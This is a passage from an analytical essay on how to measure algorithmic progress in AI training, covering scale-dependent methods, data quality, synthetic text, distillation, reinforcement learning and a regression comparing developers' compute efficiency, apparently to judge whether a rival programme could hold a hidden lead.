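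The yearly rate of progress depends on the reference method for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. The multiplier grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at 2 when measured against the same Transformers without mixture of experts, which means a rate of progress of zero. A fast rate relative to an old method is therefore not evidence that a rival is pulling ahead of current public methods.

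The zero follows from assuming that mixture of experts saves compute by the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that contradict this. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, since the larger estimate is for the smaller scale. But if either is right, at least three inventions are scale-dependent, and the scale-independent refinements contributed even less than 12 per cent of the total.

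### Extrapolating from small runs

The main weakness of the retraining study is its small scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an old model of Nvidia chip. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the runs behind the first version of the paper used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, yet the conclusions extend to 10^23 FLOP. A curve that is straight over the measured range may bend over the next five orders of magnitude.

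Small changes in slope also have large effects at that distance. When the researchers kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the difference without fixing the loss anywhere in the measured range, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The first range is more reasonable because it is consistent with the measurements. It includes the observational total of 22,000, so the experiments cannot settle whether that total is right. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the gain throughout these tests, which makes that finding more certain than the total.

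The slope for LSTMs may be wrong. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers but have published little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of the network during training. Similar improvements could narrow the gap with Transformers or change how it grows.

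Scale dependence also doesn't fully explain recent progress. Anson Ho notes that models improved over the year before his essay with little growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Progress at a fixed size and with fixed data

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), studied the source of the gains using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a fixed text dataset as fast as they can. The model may use about 124 million parameters for each token, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The organisers keep the code and training curves of every record, so Gundlach could estimate the operations used as well as the time.

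The compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 30. Gundlach treats the starting recipe as typical of 2019 and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives about 1.6 times a year. The contest's entrants made the gain in about two years, and spreading it over that period would give more than 5 times a year. His figure therefore holds only if the contest fairly represents progress over the whole period since GPT-2.

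The result is very close to the 1.58 times a year that he derives from the 2025 version of the joint paper for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. He admits that the match looks suspicious, and it does not hold over shorter periods. For 2019 to 2023, the joint paper implies a total gain of 2.85 times, while the contest implies 6.8 times. He suspects that the joint paper missed some inventions and that entrants tuned their methods to the contest.

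Some of the winning methods may also fail in larger models, as Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said of several. The gains were slightly greater at the smaller sizes. A rival's small experiments could therefore overstate the value of some methods at full scale, and they would understate the value of a new architecture with a steeper scaling curve.

### Byrnes's breakdown and Amodei's compute multipliers

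Byrnes also arrives at a slow rate, by adding up known inventions. He estimates that core learning methods, such as architectures and optimisers, have raised efficiency at most about 10-fold since 2018, or 30 per cent a year, not counting the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes perhaps 3-fold to mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold to the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2-fold to newer methods. He separately counts better data, techniques that let models handle long texts, better use of the hardware, and additions such as reinforcement learning, which he thinks a single efficiency number describes badly.

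Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, says he has never trained a language model, and he presents the estimate as rough. His first estimate was 3 to 5 times. He raised it after readers listed methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that one reader credited with a twofold saving. A reply on behalf of the retraining study pointed out that these methods came after 2023, the last year the study covers.

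To check his breakdown, Byrnes used nanochat, a small training project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing time, and Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000. Byrnes splits the resulting 600-fold fall in cost as follows:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of hardware) × 8 (better data)

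Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The other three are guesses that multiply to the right total, so the check shows that Byrnes's account is possible but does not confirm it. Gundlach offers some support for one guess. He calculates from a 2024 replication of the largest GPT-2 model that better use of hardware gave a saving of about 2.25 times, though he warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. Cheaper chips and better use of them do not reduce the number of operations, so for training compute Byrnes's split gives a multiplier of 5 × 8 = 40, or about 1.7 times a year.

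Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes progress is much faster. He writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading AI company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", many worth about 1.2x, some about 2x, and a very few about 10x. In 2020 his team estimated algorithmic progress at 1.68x a year, and he guesses the rate is now about 4x.

Byrnes finds this implausible, since a fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to about 16,000-fold. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, so they run at 40 per cent of peak speed instead of 60. Its engineers then restore the 60 per cent. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold gain, and an analyst also counts all the new chips at 60 per cent, the total includes the same gain twice. Running chips closer to peak speed could add little lasting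 gain anyway. One reader collected published figures for training runs from 2019 to 2025, and the chips ran at between 30 and 55 per cent of peak in all of them.

Another reader objected that Amodei described 4 times as the current rate and made no claim about the previous seven years. Byrnes replied that three of the rare tenfold discoveries would together give a 1,000-fold gain, even without the smaller ones.

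A simpler explanation for part of the disagreement may be that Amodei's estimate of 4 times a year includes hardware gains. He describes a multiplier as a fall in the dollar cost of a given performance, lists new hardware among its causes, and says that the older figure of 1.68 leaves hardware out. If his estimate includes hardware that gets 30 per cent cheaper to use each year, about 3 times a year remains for everything else. That is still well above 1.6 or 1.7, and better data may explain some of the difference. Amodei, unlike Byrnes and Gundlach, also knows Anthropic's unpublished methods, but he offers no data for his guess.

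### What a rival could gain

Ordinary refinements would probably give a rival a modest multiplier. If it has six unpublished methods worth 1.2 times each and one worth 2 times, which are the common sizes on Amodei's list, they multiply to about 6. The true total may be lower if the rival tested each method separately, because their gains can overlap. In the retraining experiments, the combined gain from the four Transformer components was between 22 and 78 per cent of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale, depending on how the researchers measured it. The same overlap would reduce the 6 to between 1.5 and 4.

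A change of architecture could bring a much larger gain. The 2025 version of the retraining study put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 91 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60 times from published results. A developer that had kept the Transformer to itself might therefore have had an efficiency multiplier in the tens within a year or two. Such changes are rare. Gundlach and colleagues identified only two large scale-dependent gains between 2012 and 2023, the Transformer and a better way of dividing compute, and the researchers behind both published them.

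A programme with little compute would also struggle to find such a method. Byrnes suggests that the mistake behind the Chinchilla correction survived for two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. Forethought similarly argues that at 2026 scale even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, whereas in small experiments a well-tuned old method can hide the advantage of a new one. An analyst should therefore set a separate upper bound on m for each level of training compute the rival might have, and allow for a large multiplier mainly at the highest levels.

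## Gains from data, distillation and post-training

In their retraining experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web pages and stopped at pre-training, so they left out better data, distillation and post-training. All three can raise a model's quality while adding little to the training compute an outsider would estimate.

### Better data

Developers filter web text to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages, often with a small model that scores each page. They choose the shares of web text, books, code and other material in the training mixture. They pay experts to write questions with worked answers, and they make synthetic text by asking a model to write new documents or rephrase existing ones. None of this changes the compute estimate 6 × N × D, because a token of spam takes as much compute to train on as a token from a good textbook.

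In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He mainly compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which performs far better even though he says their architectures and training setups are practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset with vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge compares this to coaching a child for an exam. He suspects that Llama 2 still holds more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. He also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he can tell, most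 of it came from large AI developers.

Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence and calls his case "theoretically just vibes". Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds it plausible but doubts that it fully explains the numbers, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. The argument also explains some estimates better than others. Adding thousands of mathematics problems to the training data may do little to improve loss on standard text, the measure behind the halving time of 8.4 months, but it would improve scores on mathematics benchmarks much more.

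As a test, Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, or 1.51 per year. Six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 per year.

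These figures are close to the guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where Byrnes credited data with a factor of 8 and core learning methods with a factor of 5. But the two measured savings do not multiply. When the researchers changed the recipe and the dataset together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings (12 × 3.7) gives 44. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. The joint figure is safer to use for compute savings.

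The experiment may overstate the value of filtering in large models. Useless text does more harm to a small model because it has less capacity. A large model can absorb mediocre text, and strict filtering would force its developer to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. The researchers also note that many changes to model recipes matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show. However, they did not test synthetic or expert-written data, so the total contribution of data could be larger than 12.

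Differences between datasets persist at larger scales. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each. The models' average scores on ten tasks were 60.1 with Nvidia's own filtered dataset, and 57.0 and 53.2 with two other public datasets. All three datasets were carefully filtered, so even the choice between filtered datasets can change a model's average score by several points.

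### Synthetic text and the choice of reference

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks was worse.

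The reference in that study was unfiltered web text, which no serious developer would use today. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports gains that vary widely with the reference. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's rephrased text needed 23 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores that a lightly curated public dataset gave after 180 billion, a 7.7-fold reduction. Against a mixture containing Nvidia's public synthetic data, the reduction in tokens was 2.7-fold.

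The 2.7 figure is more relevant for estimating a hidden lead, because anyone can download Nvidia's data. Even 2.7 may be too high. The Nvidia mixture took 60 per cent of its tokens from the lightly curated dataset, so a better public mixture could probably narrow the gap. DatologyAI also sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large number.

### Whether data gains last at scale

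*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of better data that look the same at a fixed training budget. Better data may let a model learn the same things sooner (acceleration) or raise the best performance it can reach (advancement). The benefit of acceleration fades as the budget grows, because a model trained on ordinary data eventually catches up.

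Data selection can improve a model only if the ordinary training data differ from the tasks that matter, a result shown first in a simple mathematical model of learning and then in language models. If the two match, the ordinary data already give the best attainable result. In one experiment, the training and test data both contained seven kinds of text in equal shares. Five methods for choosing a better training mixture gave perplexities (a measure of error closely related to loss) between 19.66 and 20.17. Equal shares gave 19.71, and repeated runs varied by about 0.15, so even the best method gave no measurable gain. In settings with a clear mismatch, the gains lasted up to the largest budgets tested.

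In the scaling law, better data lowers the irreducible loss, L₀. The efficiency multiplier then rises without limit as the target loss approaches the old L₀, and no amount of compute would reach a loss below that point with the old data. Kang and colleagues estimated that mixing in rephrased text lowers L₀ on their test material, though they inferred this from small models.

A state that cares about particular tasks, such as programming or a branch of science, will find little relevant material in ordinary web text. Improving its training data could therefore give a large and lasting efficiency multiplier on those tasks, but a much smaller one on a broad set of tests.

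### The cost of preparing data

Filtering and rewriting text also take compute, and estimates of training compute usually leave this out. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) gives the full breakdown for a small open reasoning model. Selecting the data took about 6,800 GPU hours and training took 38,600, so selection accounted for 15 per cent of the total.

Synthetic text can add proportionally much more compute in small experiments. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes models with at most 600 million parameters that were trained partly on paraphrases written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The paper excludes the paraphrasing from training compute on the grounds that it can be done separately. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2N operations to write a token and 6N to train on one, so each paraphrased token took about 3.4 billion operations to write and about 3.6 billion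 to train the largest model on. Counting the paraphrasing would nearly double the largest model's compute per synthetic token and increase that of the smaller models several times over.

This omission matters less for frontier models. Using an 8-billion-parameter model to write text for a 100-billion-parameter model adds less than 3 per cent to the compute needed to train on that text. Savings measured in small experiments may partly come from not counting the compute used to generate the text, but the same methods would add little compute to a large programme.

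### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and records its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. The teacher may have learned to solve hard problems through many failed attempts, but the student avoids much of that work because it trains mainly on the finished solutions.

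DistilBERT, an early example cited by Ho, kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. That is more than 30 times less compute if only the student is counted. Training both models took 103 per cent of the compute used to train BERT alone.

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models by training them on R1's outputs. Epoch AI lists the models' scores on the competition mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH and the science benchmark GPQA. Parameter counts include only the parameters active for each token.

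| Model | Parameters (billion) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student loses only 13 points on MATH but 51 on AIME, and on GPQA it scores not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. An analyst with only the MATH scores would greatly overestimate the student's general ability.

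Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates for R1 itself. This excludes the far larger run in which Alibaba had already pre-trained the student model.

### How far distillation can close a compute gap

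There is less evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, a fully open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Another hint comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

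Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but probably does not close it. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 5, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be behind by a factor of 2 to 3. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so a follower cannot rely on distillation alone.

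In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and widely used method, but says these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

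The split suggests that MiniMax benefited far more than DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. At the implied average of about 7,700 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield only about 1.2 billion tokens, which might help with particular skills but could hardly explain the overall quality of its models.

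### Whose compute to count

As with gpt-oss-20b, leaving out the teacher's compute makes the student developer's methods look more efficient than they are. Suppose a company trains a student with 10^25 FLOP, and public methods without a teacher would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a multiplier of 5. But another company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train the teacher. If the first company's methods are otherwise ordinary, their multiplier without the teacher is 1.

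The mistake becomes serious when the analyst uses the factor of 5 to forecast a larger project. If the rival later spends 10^27 FLOP on a model meant to surpass every existing one, it will have no stronger teacher to distill from. Its effective compute would be about 10^27 FLOP, but the analyst would forecast 5 × 10^27.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's does not solve the problem either. The total of 2.1 × 10^26 would give a multiplier of about 0.24, which would make a sensible developer look inefficient. One teacher can also help train many students and serve millions of customers, and there is no agreed way to divide its compute among them. Epoch AI raises this question even within a single company, since OpenAI may have used a larger model to write training text for a smaller one.

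A forecast of how quickly a follower will catch up should include the compute saved by distillation, provided the follower keeps access to a teacher model, but an estimate for a programme that may already be ahead should not.

### Post-training and reasoning at run time

Reinforcement learning on tasks has a model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. It teaches models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this type, and several rivals produced their own within months.

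Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the gain in the same way as Ho's comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. It divides the pre-training compute that would have matched o1's score by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. This gives a gain of about ninefold on GPQA Diamond. Estimates across several benchmarks and model pairs range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about tenfold. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their predecessors.

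Much of that gain comes from compute that the model uses after training. Epoch could compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning because the model can answer either way. Extended reasoning made its output 10 to 20 times longer. If the model is an earlier Claude with reasoning training added, that training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally. For a total gain of 10 times, each would have contributed a factor of roughly 3.

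When a model can reason before answering, its pre-training compute no longer corresponds to a single level of capability. The same trained model gets one score when it answers at once and another when it reasons for 64,000 tokens, so estimating effective compute from the score gives a different result for each setting. The gain from reasoning also varies by subject. With the 64,000-token budget, the estimated gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times higher on a mathematics benchmark than on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch examined showed essentially no gain, including one that asks models where a photograph was taken.

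Adding post-training compute to the total does not fix the formula, because an operation in reinforcement learning doesn't improve a model by the same amount as one in pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The first increases in post-training still improved models a lot for the compute they used, because developers started from so little, and they let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

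Public data on post-training compute are scarce. An outsider can estimate pre-training compute from the number of parameters and tokens alone, and many developers of open models publish both. To estimate compute for reinforcement learning, the outsider would need to know how many problems the model attempted, how many times it attempted each one, and how long the attempts were. Ho says there is too little public information even to estimate a growth trend. *MobileLLM-R1* reports 600 GPU hours of post-training, under 2 per cent of the training total, but a model with less than a billion parameters is a poor guide to frontier models.

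Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. One estimate cited by Epoch AI has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with an unchanged pre-training budget in eight months. If a rival's post-training compute could be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent of its pre-training compute, its total training compute is uncertain by a factor of only two. The effect on capability could be closer to a factor of ten, and an outsider would attribute nearly all of that to the efficiency multiplier.

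### What a state could build in secret

| Source of gain | Reported saving | What a programme needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better public datasets | 12 times over six years, at 10^19 FLOP | Web text, small models for filtering, test runs |
| Rephrased text | 5–10 times against unfiltered web text; 2.7 times against a mixture with Nvidia's synthetic data | An open model with a few billion parameters |
| Expert-written data | No public estimate | Money and specialists |
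| Distillation | Probably several times on broad tests | Outputs of a stronger model |
| Reinforcement learning and reasoning | About 10 times on some benchmarks, with a range of 1–100 | Checkable tasks and compute for experiments |

A state could do everything in the table except distillation without contact with foreign developers. Although rephrasing can resemble distillation, it does not depend on a strong teacher, because most of the information comes from the original page. Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter model, and *BeyondWeb* reports little benefit from using models larger than 3 billion parameters. Models suitable for rephrasing are free to download.

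Most of these savings are already part of the public frontier, however. The 12-fold gain came entirely from public datasets, and DeepSeek has described how it trained R1. A state that had fallen behind could use these methods to raise its multiplier, but a state would gain a hidden lead only by improving on the public versions. Such an improvement seems most likely in expert-written data and reinforcement learning tasks. Leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on data and publish little about it, and a government could add restricted technical records and its own specialists. No public study estimates how much such material would help.

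Distillation from a closed model depends on its owner, who can block accounts or keep the best models for selected customers. Open models remain available to anyone who has downloaded them, so a state could distil from them unobserved, but so could everyone else. A programme that is already ahead can distil only from its own models. It can let its best model reason at great length, keep the correct answers, and train the next model to reach them more quickly. This needs no outside access and uses compute from the programme's own chips.

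## How far developers differ at the same moment

Two companies that release models in the same month can get very different results from the same training compute. The largest study of these differences is MIT's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Efficiency differed between developers by a factor of up to about 61, but the study attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute.

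### A regression on 809 models

The researchers measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, after subtracting the marks that a model would get by guessing. They converted each corrected score y, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

Y = ln(y / (1 − y))

A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 73 per cent has 1, and 88 per cent has 2. Raw scores flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent, but log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The regression is

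Y = β₀ + β_C × log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Here C is training compute, δ_t is the same for every model released in period t, ν_j is a constant for developer j, and ε_i is whatever remains unexplained about model i. The first of the three periods, late 2022 to September 2023, is the reference. Ten large developers each have their own term. The others form three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the least ("small developers") is the reference.

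The fitted value of β_C is 0.789, so ten times more compute would lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The other terms can be converted into the amount of compute that would have the same effect:

M = 10^(δ_t / β_C)

For the third and last period, δ_t is 0.692, so the efficiency multiplier M is 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or 7.5. This means a developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute than a similar developer in early 2023 to reach the same score. But δ_t was slightly higher in the second period, at 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress between the second period and the third, which makes 7.5 a poor basis for a yearly rate.

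The table applies the same conversion to the published developer coefficients, with small developers as the reference. The ranges are approximate because they include the standard error of each developer's term but not the uncertainty in β_C.

| Developer | Efficiency multiplier against small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37–99 |
| 01-AI | 23 | 9–57 |
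| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are almost uninformative. Mertens and colleagues normally gave a developer its own term only if it had more than three models, but they made an exception for these developers because their models were so prominent.

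The 61-fold advantage over small developers is also hard to compare with an advantage over a competent rival. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries derive from only 211 base models. When an entry was a modified version of another model, the researchers assigned it the base model's training tokens. Many of the small developers therefore probably modified someone else's model rather than training one from scratch.

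The ranking changes when the regression covers only the 61 larger models from major developers. Across all 809 models, Microsoft comes out 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek and nearly 6 times as efficient as OpenAI. Among the larger models, Microsoft is only 1.3 times as efficient as DeepSeek, and OpenAI is about 3 times as efficient as Microsoft. The two developers furthest apart are now xAI and Meta, and they still differ by a factor of about 50. Because the ranking depends so heavily on which models are included, no single company's position in the table is reliable.

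Models from the same developer differ too. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a test of competition mathematics, the gap is 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, fine-tuning and specialisation as causes. A model built for programming may do badly on a general exam even if it was trained efficiently, so some of the 41-fold gap reflects different purposes.

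### Why compute still dominates at the top

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. The researchers attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares are harder to interpret than a breakdown of the change between the two models.

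| Component | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | 5,000 times |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 times |
| Developer | +0.3 | About 2 times |
| Individual model | −1.3 | About 1/45 |
| Total | +2.5 | |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. The other gains are small compared with the 5,000-fold increase in compute, and GPT-4.5's inefficiency relative to OpenAI's other models cancels some of the improvement.

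The largest efficiency gains appear at lower scores. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first model in the data from a major developer to reach a corrected score of 15 per cent, with about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less. Developer-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction. If small developers are included, the compute needed to reach 15 per cent fell by a factor of about 8,000.

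One company can be tens of times more efficient than another at making small models, even if most of the best 2025 model's advantage over the best 2023 model comes from compute.

However, the factor of 5,000 measures growth over about two years, not the gap between companies competing at the same time. If one company trains with 10^26 FLOP and another with 3 × 10^25, the second is ahead if its algorithms are four times as efficient. Efficiency therefore matters more when comparing companies at the same moment than the figure of 80 to 90 per cent suggests.

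### Errors in the compute figures

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5. For 16 closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on a table kept by Alan D. Thompson, a different person from the Thompson who co-wrote the study. He first estimates the number of parameters, then multiplies it by an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters for a first estimate of the dataset's size. An error in the parameter count can then enter the compute estimate twice, so a count that is double the true number can make the compute estimate four times too high.

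The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, 10^27.6 or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, looks far too large. From satellite images and other evidence, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less than the study's figure. Such an overestimate would explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient in the breakdown.

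By Epoch's figures, compute grew by a factor of about 160 to 720 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. If β_C stays at 0.789, that growth would account for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, which still makes compute the main cause. But β_C is only 0.467 in the regression on larger models, and at that value compute would account for 1.0 to 1.3, about half the rise at most. β_C may be lower in that regression because compute for the largest models is overstated, which would make extra compute look less useful than it is.

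Mertens and colleagues anticipated the problem and repeated the analysis without the 16 models. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, with a corrected score of 73.2 per cent, and compute again appears to be the largest contributor. However, their compute figure for V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches the usual formula's result when N includes all 671 billion of V3's parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, and the formula should count only those. The study appears to overstate V3's compute by a factor of about 18.

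By the lower count, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The extra compute accounts for roughly 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds between their scores, and the rest would have to come from better methods. The rerun therefore does not confirm that compute is the main factor. The same error makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is, which partly explains why it is at the bottom of the table.

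### What the regression counts as efficiency

The developer term captures anything that raises a company's MMLU-Pro scores without adding to its recorded compute, including not only better architectures but also practice on similar exam questions and distillation from another company's model. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in their definition of "secret sauce". The mathematics results suggest that some developers aimed at particular tests, since shared progress (11 times) and the gap within developers are both larger there than on MMLU-Pro.

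The developer term is also fixed for the whole period. If a company doubles its efficiency halfway through, the regression assigns the company one average value and includes the change in the terms for individual models. Some of the 41-fold gap within developers may therefore be progress over time. The researchers got similar developer estimates when they tried quarterly periods and smooth time trends, but neither alternative allows one company to improve faster than the others.

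The data mostly omit reasoning models, the largest sudden advance of those years. The researchers excluded ten of them, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use to answer questions. With the ten included, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, five months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

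Analysts disagree about how efficient individual companies are. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, but xAI has the highest multiplier in the regression on larger models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek-R1 achieved benchmark results comparable to o1's, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and offers 4 × 10^25 as a "speculative guesstimate" for o1. Taken at face value, these figures make DeepSeek ten times as efficient as OpenAI. In the MIT regression, OpenAI is four to five times as efficient as DeepSeek, so the two estimates of their relative efficiency differ by a factor of nearly 50. The error in V3's parameter count is large enough to explain much of that difference.

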